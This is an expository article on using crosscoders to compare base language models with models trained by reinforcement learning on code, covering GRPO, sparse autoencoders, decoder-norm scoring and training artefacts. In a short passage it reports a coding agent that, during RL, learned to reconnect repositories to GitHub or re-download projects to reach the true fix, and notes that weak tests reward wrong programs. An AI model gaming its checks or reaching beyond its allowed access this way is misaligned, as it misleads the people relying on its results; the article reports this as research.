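# Crosscoder comparison of base language models with models trained by reinforcement learning on code

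## Code reinforcement learning, activations and sparse dictionaries

Model diffing is the study of what further training changes inside a neural network. A researcher runs a language model from before that training (the base model) and from after it (the tuned model) on the same text, then compares their internal activations. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a dictionary of concepts learned from both models at once and used to check whether a concept appears in only one of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Minder, Dumas and colleagues later used it to compare a small open model with its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

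In reinforcement learning on code, a model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the programs that work more likely. Test scores measure how much the model improves, but they reveal little about what changed inside it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a crosscoder study of a model whose only further training was reinforcement learning on code, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of training, such as training for mathematics, tool use and chat.

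### One step of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own outputs, using an automatic check of correctness to determine the reward. In code RL, the check runs the program, usually against tests. A test can be a single line, such as `assert f(input) == output`, the form used in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). This line calls the function on an input whose correct output is known and raises an error if the function returns anything else.

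Suppose the problem asks for a function that returns the median of a list. The model writes 16 programs, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Four of them are correct. The other twelve forget that a list of even length has two middle elements, and they fail a test. Each passing program gets a reward of 1 and each failing program a reward of 0. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then scores every program against the others written for the same problem:

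$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of program $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's 16 rewards, and $A_i$ is the program's "advantage". With four passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The training step changes the weights to make the tokens of passing programs more probable and those of failing programs less probable, in proportion to these scores. A clipping rule limits how much any token's probability can gain from one update, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. For scale, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step in *DeepSeek-R1* and trained for 10,400 steps.

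If all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every token in a program receives the same advantage, so the line that handles even-length lists gets as much credit as the variable names and comments. Over many groups, accidental habits should average out, but training reinforces any habit that correlates with passing, even if it has little to do with programming. It also reinforces wrong programs that pass weak tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) says that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". An internal change after code RL therefore may not reflect a gain in coding skill.

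GRPO now has several variants. The version in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, drops the drift penalty, discards groups with identical rewards, and no longer divides by the standard deviation. That division inflated the scores on very easy and very hard problems. For example, if only one program in a group of 16 passes, that program scores +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it. The Olmo team also tried two rewards for code, one equal to the share of tests passed and one given only if every test passes.

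The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate supplied example outputs. *DeepSeekMath* puts both methods in one framework. SFT raises the probability of every supplied example with a weight of 1, while GRPO weights the model's own samples by relative reward, which can be negative. SFT can therefore pull a model towards text it would never have written, whereas RL can reinforce a passing program only after the model has produced one.

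This suggests that RL mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and the same paper offers some early evidence for that. Its RL-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did better than the SFT model when scored on the majority answer among several samples, but not when a single correct sample was enough. RL had apparently made correct answers more likely where the model could already produce them. However, the experiment was on mathematics and used a trained reward model instead of an automatic check. The argument also weakens as training gets longer, because each step samples from a model that earlier steps have already changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by RL alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition during training, and by the end it may well have been learning from solutions that the base model would practically never have produced.

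### A current recipe

Real training pipelines are more complicated than the typical example. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for coding agents with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The team continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, largely code, then applied SFT, and then built several specialist models from the result, two of them with RL.

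One specialist model learned from single-turn tasks, in which it gives one answer that is checked with unit tests. The tasks went beyond competition puzzles to library calls, file formats, several programming languages and fixing security holes. Since no human wrote tests for these tasks, the team had models generate many candidate tests and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most. The majority of solutions can be wrong, so the resulting tests may reward incorrect code.

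The other specialist learned from multi-turn tasks. The model received a software repository with a bug, called tools to read and edit files and run commands, and continued after looking at the results. The reward covered the whole trajectory and depended on whether the task was complete at the end. The team added a penalty for exceeding a maximum number of turns and another that applied only to the tokens of malformed tool calls. The average number of turns rose from 50 to 130 during training.

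The tasks came from real GitHub projects whose history contained the true fix. The team had removed the obvious links to that history, but besides fixing bugs, the model learned to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download the project again. The team then blocked any tool call that combined a repository link with a network command, and reports that manual inspection found the behaviour effectively gone.

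In the last stage, the team distilled the specialists into the SFT model, training it to reproduce their behavior, so the released model acquired the results of RL only indirectly. A diff between the published base and final models would mix the effects of SFT, distillation and RL, with no way to separate them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model make a cleaner pair because no SFT came between them, but the RL rewards covered mathematics and logic as well as code.

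### How one vector holds many concepts

For each token it processes, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) keeps a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and in this field an activation is the stream's value at one layer and one token. Because layers add to the stream, much later layers can still read what an early layer wrote.

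Most work on reading activations rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write as

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on text $x$, $a_i$ is a fixed direction that stands for concept $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present. A vector of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably needs far more concepts than that, and the proposed answer is superposition: the model uses more directions than it has dimensions and lets them overlap a little.

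*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which a single number stores two concepts. One concept might be "inside a regular expression" and the other "inside a French sentence", each 1 when on and 0 when off. The stored number is the first minus the second, so +1 means the regular expression, −1 means the French, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on for 1% of tokens, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 tokens, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers 99% of the variance of each concept. A linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the concepts are.

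Garg and colleagues prove that if concepts are sparse, with at most $k$ of $m$ active at a time, roughly $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read any of them linearly. For a fixed $k$, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer. The result shows what a layer could store, but not that any trained model stores its concepts this way.

Overlapping directions cause interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping concept that is active. This complicates any claim that a base model lacks a concept. A weak reading may be leakage from another concept, and, as the two-concept example shows, a model can store a concept almost perfectly even when a linear reading of it is poor.

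### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher the directions $a_i$. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from a large collection of activations. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation itself, and each hidden unit is a latent, an entry in the dictionary that ought to stand for one concept. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the active ones:

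$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

which is the loss of Lindsey and colleagues for a single layer of a single model, with the weight $\lambda$ written out. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term punishes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The length $\|d_i\|$ is there to close a loophole, since otherwise training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector long, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

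Two measures of sparsity recur throughout this literature. L0 is the number of active latents, and L1 is the sum of their sizes. If the latents on some token are 3, 0, 0.5 and 0, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Researchers want a low L0, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so the loss above uses a weighted L1 instead. L1 penalizes a latent for being large as well as for being active, which pushes it below the value that would best reconstruct the activation. As an example of a typical L0, Minder and colleagues tuned their dictionaries to 100.

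To find out what a latent stands for, people look at the tokens on which it is most active, or have another language model write and score a description. Using such scores, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found latents easier to interpret on average than single neurons. Theory also gives some reason to hope that sparsity leads to the right dictionary and not just a convenient one. Assuming that activations are exact sparse sums and that concepts occur in every combination, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that an efficient rival dictionary must use at least twice as many entries as the correct one on some input. The paper compares this to removing a word from a language, which would leave some situation needing twice as many words to describe.

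Trained models meet neither condition exactly, and the empirical evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses a latent. Better evidence comes from changing the latent during a run and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

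### New, strengthened or redeployed

This vocabulary lets us state the question about code RL fairly precisely. A concept that matters to the tuned model may be new, an old one that the model now uses more strongly, or an old one that it uses in new places. The examples below are invented.

A concept is new if it has a direction in the tuned model but none in the base model. For example, "this program will be too slow for the stated input size" would be a new concept if the tuned model's activations encoded it, say at the second of two nested loops over a million items, and the base model's activations did not encode it on any text.

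When training strengthens a concept, both models have the direction for it, and that direction is active on the same tokens, but its activation is larger after training. For example, both models might represent "this loop bound may be off by one" at the same point in a program, with a strength of 1 in the base model and 4 in the tuned model. That difference could be enough to change the next token from `n` to `n + 1`.

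A redeployed concept keeps its direction and roughly its strength, but becomes active on text where it used to be inactive. For example, the base model might represent "the result differs from what was expected" when it reads error reports. After code RL, the same direction might also become active while the model is halfway through writing a faulty function, before any test has run.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which of these has happened. DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden increase in the word "wait" while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was reflecting on its solutions. A new internal signal that a derivation has gone wrong could produce this text, but so could redeployment or strengthening, which seems the natural guess because the base model could already write "wait". The Qwen agent's trick with GitHub is ambiguous in the same way. The commands are ordinary, and training could have added a new use for them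 or a new concept such as "the answer already exists somewhere within reach". Researchers studying fine-tuning have mostly guessed that it repurposes existing capabilities, but Minder and colleagues note that conclusive evidence for this is still missing.

The boundaries between the outcomes also depend on the activation function and the text used for the comparison. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a concept that the base model represents just below a latent's threshold looks absent from that model, and a modest strengthening will look like a new concept. If each model runs on its own outputs, a latent for self-checking will be active more often in the tuned model because that model writes more self-checks. Running both models on identical text removes this problem, but if that text is all ordinary web pages, the comparison may miss a concept redeployed to the middle of half-written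 solutions. The shared text therefore has to include programs of the kind that the tuned model writes.

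## How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of latents for both models. Each latent has one activation per token and two decoder vectors, one for reconstructing the base model's activation and one for the tuned model's. If a researcher instead trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, the two dictionaries would be hard to compare. Each training run produces its own set of latents in its own order, so latent 500 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 500 in the other.

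Lindsey and colleagues first tried the crosscoder on the layers of a single model. They found that a concept's direction often drifts from one layer to the next, a problem for any method that recognises concepts by direction. A crosscoder can assign two directions to the same latent, whatever the angle between them, if the concept is active on the same text in both layers. In a comparison of two models, training could therefore rotate a concept's direction without making the concept look new.

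### From text to shared latents

The researcher runs both models on the same text and, for every token, saves a pair of activations from one layer, $h^{base}$ and $h^{tuned}$. Most studies use a layer near the middle. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) collected 100 million pairs from an equal mix of web pages and chats. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) used 400 million tokens, half general text and half DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code.

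Researchers usually rescale the activations before training so that both models have equal weight in the loss. If the tuned model's activations were twice as long as the base model's, the same relative error would add four times as much to the loss, and the dictionary would mostly represent the tuned model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models' activations to the same median length.

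The encoder then adds up a contribution from each model and applies ReLU:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i^{base} \cdot h^{base} + e_i^{tuned} \cdot h^{tuned} + b_i\right)$$

Here $e_i^{base}$ and $e_i^{tuned}$ are the two encoder vectors of latent $i$, and $b_i$ is its bias. The result $f_i$ is a single number, and both decoders use it:

$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{tuned} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{tuned} + b^{tuned}$$

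Training adjusts all of these vectors together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{base} - \hat{h}^{base}\|^2 + \|h^{tuned} - \hat{h}^{tuned}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{tuned}\|\right)$$

In an invented example, each model's activation vector has only two numbers, and both models are reading a loop whose upper bound looks wrong. Latent 1 stands for "inside a loop" and has the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models. Latent 2 stands for "this bound may be off by one", and its decoder vector is (0, 0.2) in the base model and (0, 1) in the tuned model. The encoder gives latent 1 an activation of 2 and latent 2 an activation of 3. With zero biases, the base reconstruction is (2, 0.6) and the tuned reconstruction is (2, 3). If the true activations are (2, 0.5) in the base model and (2, 3.1) in the tuned model, the squared errors total 0.02. The penalty is $\lambda[2(1 +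 1) + 3(0.2 + 1)] = 7.6\lambda$.

Apart from the penalty, training a crosscoder is much like training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the two activations joined end to end. The joined version normally weights each latent by the length of its joined decoder vector, which for latent 2 is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.02. Deleting the small base vector would reduce this weight by only about 0.02, to 1. With the summed norms, deleting it reduces the weight from 1.2 to 1, about ten times as much. The sum therefore pushes small decoder vectors to zero much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues use the sum partly for this reason, but say that the joined version may be better when the goal isn't to find model-specific latents, because it reconstructs activations more efficiently. The sum can also cause training to delete a vector that was needed for the base model, which is one source of false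 tuned-only latents.

Many newer crosscoders replace this penalty with BatchTopK, which multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms and keeps only the largest results in a batch. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for instance, keep an average of 200 latents per token. The encoder and the two decoders stay the same.

### Scoring a latent by its decoder norms

If a latent helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations, its base decoder vector has nothing to do and should shrink towards zero. The usual way to look for new concepts is therefore to compare the lengths of the two vectors. Minder and colleagues use this relative decoder norm:

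$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{tuned}\| - \|d_i^{base}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{tuned}\|, \|d_i^{base}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0 if the tuned vector is zero, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long. Minder and colleagues classify latents scoring from 0.9 to 1.0 as tuned-only (which they call "chat-only"), those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those from 0 to 0.1 as base-only.

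For latent 2 in the example, the base norm is 0.2 and the tuned norm is 1.0. The score is ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9, the minimum for the label "tuned-only". The base model still has the concept, at a fifth of the strength. Because "tuned-only" covers base vectors from zero to a fifth of the tuned vector's length, a researcher needs to check the score before claiming that a concept is new.

Other papers use different formulas, sometimes under the same name. Baek and Tegmark divide the tuned norm by the base norm, which gives 5 here, and then convert this ratio into a "normalised relative norm":

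$$\text{NRN}_i = \frac{\|d_i^{tuned}\|}{\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{tuned}\|}$$

This gives 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, for the same latent. The natural logarithm of the plain ratio is 1.61. On this log scale, 0 means equal norms, and swapping the models only changes the sign. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also divides by the sum but puts the base norm in the numerator, so this latent would score 0.17, and a high score would mean that a latent belongs to the base model. Both *Delta-Crosscoder* and Minder and colleagues credit Lindsey and colleagues for their formulas, although the two differ.

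| Tuned norm ÷ base norm | Relative decoder norm | Normalised relative norm | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

As the table shows, the same cutoff can mean different things on the two scales. A threshold of 0.9 requires the tuned vector to be five times as long as the base vector on the first scale and nine times as long on the second. Counts of tuned-only latents from two papers are comparable only if both are converted to the same scale and use the same measure of length. Baek and Tegmark measure length by adding up absolute values (the L1 norm), whereas Minder and colleagues use Euclidean length. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same Euclidean length, but the second has twice the L1 norm. If the first were a latent's base vector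 and the second its tuned vector, the latent would look perfectly shared by Euclidean length but tilted towards the tuned model by the L1 norm.

The bands also leave a gap between 0.6 and 0.9. A latent falls in this gap when its tuned vector is between 1.25 and 5 times as long as its base vector, so it is classed as neither shared nor tuned-only. Many of the concepts that code RL strengthens would probably fall here, and a study that counts only the latents in the named bands would miss them.

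A difference in overall activation scale between the two models can shift every latent's score. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model in their comparison had longer activations in general, which shifted the whole distribution of scores to the right. If a tuned model's activations were 25% longer throughout and nobody corrected for it, every evenly shared latent would score 0.6, at the edge of the band for shared latents. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of this single scaling factor for RL strengthening thousands of concepts.

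### The first two studies

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and its base model. When they plotted the relative norms, the latents fell into three obvious groups: base-specific, tuned-specific and shared. They called latents "specific" on the basis of these norms alone. Each model had between four and five thousand specific latents, about half a percent of the dictionary. They described some striking examples, such as base-model latents for conversations with an assistant that behaves quite unlike Claude, but said that these were cherry-picked and that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

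They also checked whether the two decoder vectors of each shared latent pointed the same way. Almost all did, which suggests that fine-tuning had left those concepts in place. But for a few thousand latents, roughly as many as were specific to either model, the correlation was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. A diff that looks only at norms would miss these latents, because their norms are similar in both models and so they are classed as shared.

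Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They compared Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, with its chat version. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and read the residual stream as it entered layer 14. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with language models. They excluded the special token that opens every sequence because its activations tend to be unusually large and might have destabilised training or used up latents.

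Chat models normally see each message wrapped in special control tokens, called the chat template. The researchers found that Gemma's template often "breaks the base model", so they marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead. They considered giving the template to the chat model alone, but then the two models would have read different tokens, and the pairs would no longer have matched. They worried that leaving out the template might hide some chat-specific latents that are active mainly on control tokens. This worry was reasonable, because when Minder and colleagues later included the template in their own comparison of the same models, 40% of their tuned-only latents were active mostly on its tokens. The same trade-off would come up with a coding agent, whose tool calls use markup that its base model may never have seen. Leaving out the markup could hide much of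 what RL changed, while including it could produce many differences that mostly reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with it.

The replication produced the same three groups and the same strong alignment among shared latents. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The authors could not explain this imbalance, which was absent from the Claude experiment. One chat-specific latent appeared to mark the end of an instruction, just before the assistant starts to answer. One shared latent was active at the end of an acronym in parentheses and made both models more likely to close the parenthesis. The authors looked at only a handful of latents and again chose interesting ones, so these examples are weak evidence about the typical latent.

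On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. The remaining 22% could contain differences between the models that no latent describes. The decoder biases can also hide differences. A commenter on the post pointed out that if fine-tuning makes a concept active on every token, the concept becomes a constant, and the tuned model's decoder bias can absorb it without adding to the sparsity penalty. The latent for the concept's earlier, occasional use would then look base-only, and someone might wrongly conclude that the tuned model had lost the concept.

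Both studies are best treated as a starting point. Lindsey and colleagues called their results "very preliminary", and when Minder and colleagues examined the same pair of Gemma models more closely, they found that most of the tuned-only latents identified with the original penalty were artefacts. Latents also don't always separate into three clear groups. Baek and Tegmark compared Qwen models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and found a single peak at equal norms, with the number of latents falling off exponentially on both sides. A distribution like that has no natural boundary for a tuned-only band.

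### One activation for two models

Both decoders multiply the same activation $f_i$, so a feature can differ between the models only in its decoder vectors, which are the same for all text. If a concept has strength 1 in the base model and 4 in the tuned model wherever it appears, the crosscoder can represent this exactly, with one decoder vector four times as long as the other and a score of 0.875. If the difference varies from one kind of text to another, no pair of fixed vectors can represent it.

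Suppose that a concept for "the result differs from what was expected" has strength 1 in both models on 100 tokens of error reports. After training, it also has strength 1 in the tuned model on 100 tokens in the middle of half-written functions, where its strength in the base model is 0. If a single latent is active with strength 1 on all 200 tokens, then, ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best length for its base decoder vector is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, and the best length for its tuned decoder vector is 1. The score is 0.75. A concept that doubled in strength from 0.5 to 1 on all 200 tokens would produce the same two vectors and the same score, so they don't distinguish a concept that is used in new contexts from one that became stronger.

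Training might instead split the concept into a shared latent for the error reports and a tuned-only latent for the half-written functions. This would improve reconstruction, but the second latent would look like a new concept even though the base model already had its direction. One way to catch this is to check whether the tuned-only latent's decoder vector points in the same direction as a shared latent's. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation of their work that the crosscoder has no mechanism for distinguishing a truly new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted.

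An obvious fix is to encode one model at a time. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, did this for questions that their RL-tuned model answered correctly and the base model did not. They took each model's activation at the final token, passed it through that model's half of the encoder, and averaged the difference in each latent across the questions. In the notation above, the tuned model's value is

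$$f_i^{alone} = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i^{tuned} \cdot h^{tuned} + b_i\right)$$

This gives a separate number for each model. But the encoder always summed the two models' contributions during training, so it was never trained to work with only one of them.

For example, suppose each model's activation is a single number, 1.0 for the base model and 1.1 for the tuned model. An encoder with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1.05, and one with weights of 2 and −1 gives 0.9. If the two models' activations are always this close, the encoders behave almost identically during the crosscoder's training, which therefore does little to favor one over the other. When each model is read separately, the first encoder gives 0.5 for the base model and 0.55 for the tuned model, which is the right comparison. The second gives 2 and −1.1, and ReLU turns the −1.1 into 0, so the concept seems to be missing from the tuned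 model when it is actually 10% stronger there.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, show that this happens in practice. They studied small models before and after on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes solutions and a teacher model scores every token, and trained crosscoders on the student before, the student after and the teacher. The two students' combined input to a latent can be rewritten as

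$$e^{base} \cdot h^{base} + e^{tuned} \cdot h^{tuned} = s \cdot m + n \cdot \delta$$

where $s$ is the sum of the two encoder vectors, $n$ is half their difference, $m$ is the mean of the two activations, and $\delta$ is the base activation minus the tuned one. Training learns $s$ well because $m$ is large. It barely touches $n$, because $\delta$ was only 7–12% as long as $m$, so $n$ stays close to its random starting value. In joint encoding this is harmless, since the second term contributes only 4–6% as much as the first. With one model alone, however, the input becomes $\frac{1}{2}s \cdot h + n \cdot h$ for the base model, or the same with a minus sign for the tuned one, and $n$ now multiplies a whole activation. In the crosscoders that Yu and colleagues examined, this leftover part was 1.04 to 1.29 times as large as the part that training had determined.

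This casts some doubt on the differences that Shi, Han and colleagues calculated. Averaging over many questions would not remove the error, because $n$ is a fixed vector and can shift the difference for every question in the same direction. How much the error matters depends on how close their two models were and how they initialised the encoders. Starting both halves from the same weights would, in principle, make $n$ zero initially. They also switched their chosen latents off and amplified them, and those experiments are better evidence that the latents matter than the activation differences are.

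Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that they call the swap readout. It puts the same model's activation into both students' places in the encoder. For a crosscoder with only a base and a tuned model, this would be

$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}\left((e_i^{base} + e_i^{tuned}) \cdot h + b_i\right)$$

calculated once with the base activation and once with the tuned one. The unreliable part $n$ cancels. In the example with single numbers, both encoders now give 1.0 for the base model and 1.1 for the tuned model. Their full version also keeps the teacher's activation fixed in its own place, rescales each student's activations to a common average length, and applies the activation threshold learned in training. It reconstructed the students about as well as joint encoding did, explaining 81.7% of the variance against 81.6% for one student before distillation. It also disagreed sharply with the one-model-at-a-time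 method: of the latents that were active under at least one of the two readings, only about 30% were active under both.

The swap readout shows whether a latent on a given token is active in neither model, in both with different strengths, only before training, or only after it. These distinctions are needed to separate strengthening from redeployment. The method makes the most sense when the two models are close, as they were in these experiments on mathematical reasoning. If training had moved the activations far, the two halves of the encoder could have learned different directions, and adding them together would blur the difference between the models. Nobody has yet shown whether a long run of code RL keeps the activations close or moves them far apart.

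To get separate values, Lindsey and colleagues suggest an older and simpler method, training a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and applying it to both models. A latent that is active only in the tuned model on some text is then a direct sign of redeployment. However, the dictionary has no entry for concepts the base model lacks, so these can show up only as reconstruction error or as odd combinations of old latents. They suspected that crosscoders would be the better choice when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. By that reasoning, the simpler method, or at least a combination of both, may suit a short code RL run on a heavily pretrained model.

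## Why some latents only seem new after fine-tuning

Crosscoder training can reduce a latent's base decoder vector to zero even when both models have the concept. The latent then has a relative decoder norm of 1, as if only the tuned model had the concept. Minder and colleagues traced this problem to the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder loss. They described two ways the penalty produces false tuned-only latents, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, and built a test that detects both.

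### Complete Shrinkage

Consider a latent whose activation is 1 wherever its concept appears. The concept has strength $c$ in the base model, and $b$ is the length of the latent's base decoder vector. If this vector already points in the right direction and no other latent interferes, the base model's share of the loss that Lindsey and colleagues used is

$$(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the slope of this expression with respect to $b$ is $-2(c - b) + 0.6$, which is zero at $b = c - 0.3$. The penalty therefore leaves the vector 0.3 too short, however strong the concept is. If $c$ is 0.3 or less, the best length is zero.

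The same calculation applies to the tuned model. Suppose the concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the tuned model. The decoder norms are then 0 and 0.7, and the score is 1. Keeping a base vector of length 0.3 would add 0.18 to the loss through the penalty, while deleting it adds only 0.09 in reconstruction error. The concept therefore looks wholly new, although training only made it about three times as strong.

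Common concepts are affected as much as rare ones. The error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where the latent is active, so the concept's frequency doesn't change the balance between them. The table shows how the penalty affects several pairs of strengths.

| Strength in base model | Strength in tuned model | Trained norms (base, tuned) | Score from true strengths | Score from trained norms |
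|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0, 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0, 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The L1 penalty exaggerates every difference between the models. In the last row, which is the most worrying for code RL, a weak concept that became a third stronger gets the same score as a concept the base model lacks entirely. If RL mostly makes small adjustments to existing concepts, an L1 crosscoder could report many of those concepts as new.

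Researchers already knew about a milder form of this problem in ordinary sparse autoencoders. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) showed that the L1 penalty subtracts a constant from each latent's activation and removes concepts weaker than that constant. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tackled the problem by separating the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model loses a weak concept entirely, but a crosscoder can lose it from one model's half of the dictionary and keep it in the other's, so it looks like a real difference between the models.

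The alternative penalty, based on the joined decoder vector, shortens both vectors by the same proportion. For strengths of 0.3 and 1.0, it gives norms of about 0.21 and 0.71, and the score stays at the correct 0.85. Penalizing the summed norms does bring out model-specific latents, but it can do this by making shared latents look model-specific.

### Latent Decoupling

The L1 penalty can also make a shared concept look tuned-only even when the crosscoder reconstructs it fully in both models. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 and the same direction in both models. One shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 can represent it, at a penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate latents with strength 1, one with only a base vector of length 1 and one with only a tuned vector of length 1, give the same reconstruction at a penalty of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.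 The split version has two active latents per token instead of one, but the loss is the same because the L1 penalty doesn't depend on the number of active latents.

If training produces the split version, the researcher sees a tuned-only latent and a base-only latent. Neither label describes the concept correctly. The base reconstruction still contains the base model's share of the concept, but another latent carries it, or several base latents could carry it together.

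This has more chances to happen when a concept is redeployed. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that both models represent "the result differs from what was expected" with strength 1 on 100 tokens of error reports, and that after code RL the tuned model also represents it on 100 tokens of half-written functions. The clean description uses a shared latent for the error reports and a tuned-only latent for the functions, for a total penalty of 200 + 100 = 300. The decoupled description uses a tuned-only latent for all 200 tokens and a base-only latent for the error reports, and its total penalty is also 200 + 100 = 300. Counting active latents does distinguish them, because the clean description needs 200 activations and the decoupled one needs 300.

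If the base model also represented the concept on some text where the tuned model no longer did, the clean description would need three latents, while the decoupled one would still need only two. Because a dictionary has a limited number of latents, the decoupled pair could give a lower L1 loss by leaving one free to represent something else.

Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder. In each pair, the tuned vector of a tuned-only latent and the base vector of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which means that they pointed in almost the same direction. The researchers then checked whether the two latents in each pair were strongly active on the same tokens. In about 60% of the pairs, the latents were active mainly on different text, and some hardly ever overlapped. These pairs suggest that the two models represent a concept in the same way but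 use it in different places. The search only looked for single base-only twins, so it could not find a concept that the base reconstruction builds from several latents.

### Measuring how much of a latent is in each model

Decoder norms record what training left behind, so they can't reveal their own errors. Latent Scaling goes back to the activations. It takes the latent's tuned decoder vector, multiplies it by the latent's activation on each token, and finds the single factor that makes the result fit the base model's activations best:

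$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{tuned} - h^{base}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and for any set of target vectors $y_i$ the solution is

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{tuned} \cdot y_i}{\|d_j^{tuned}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

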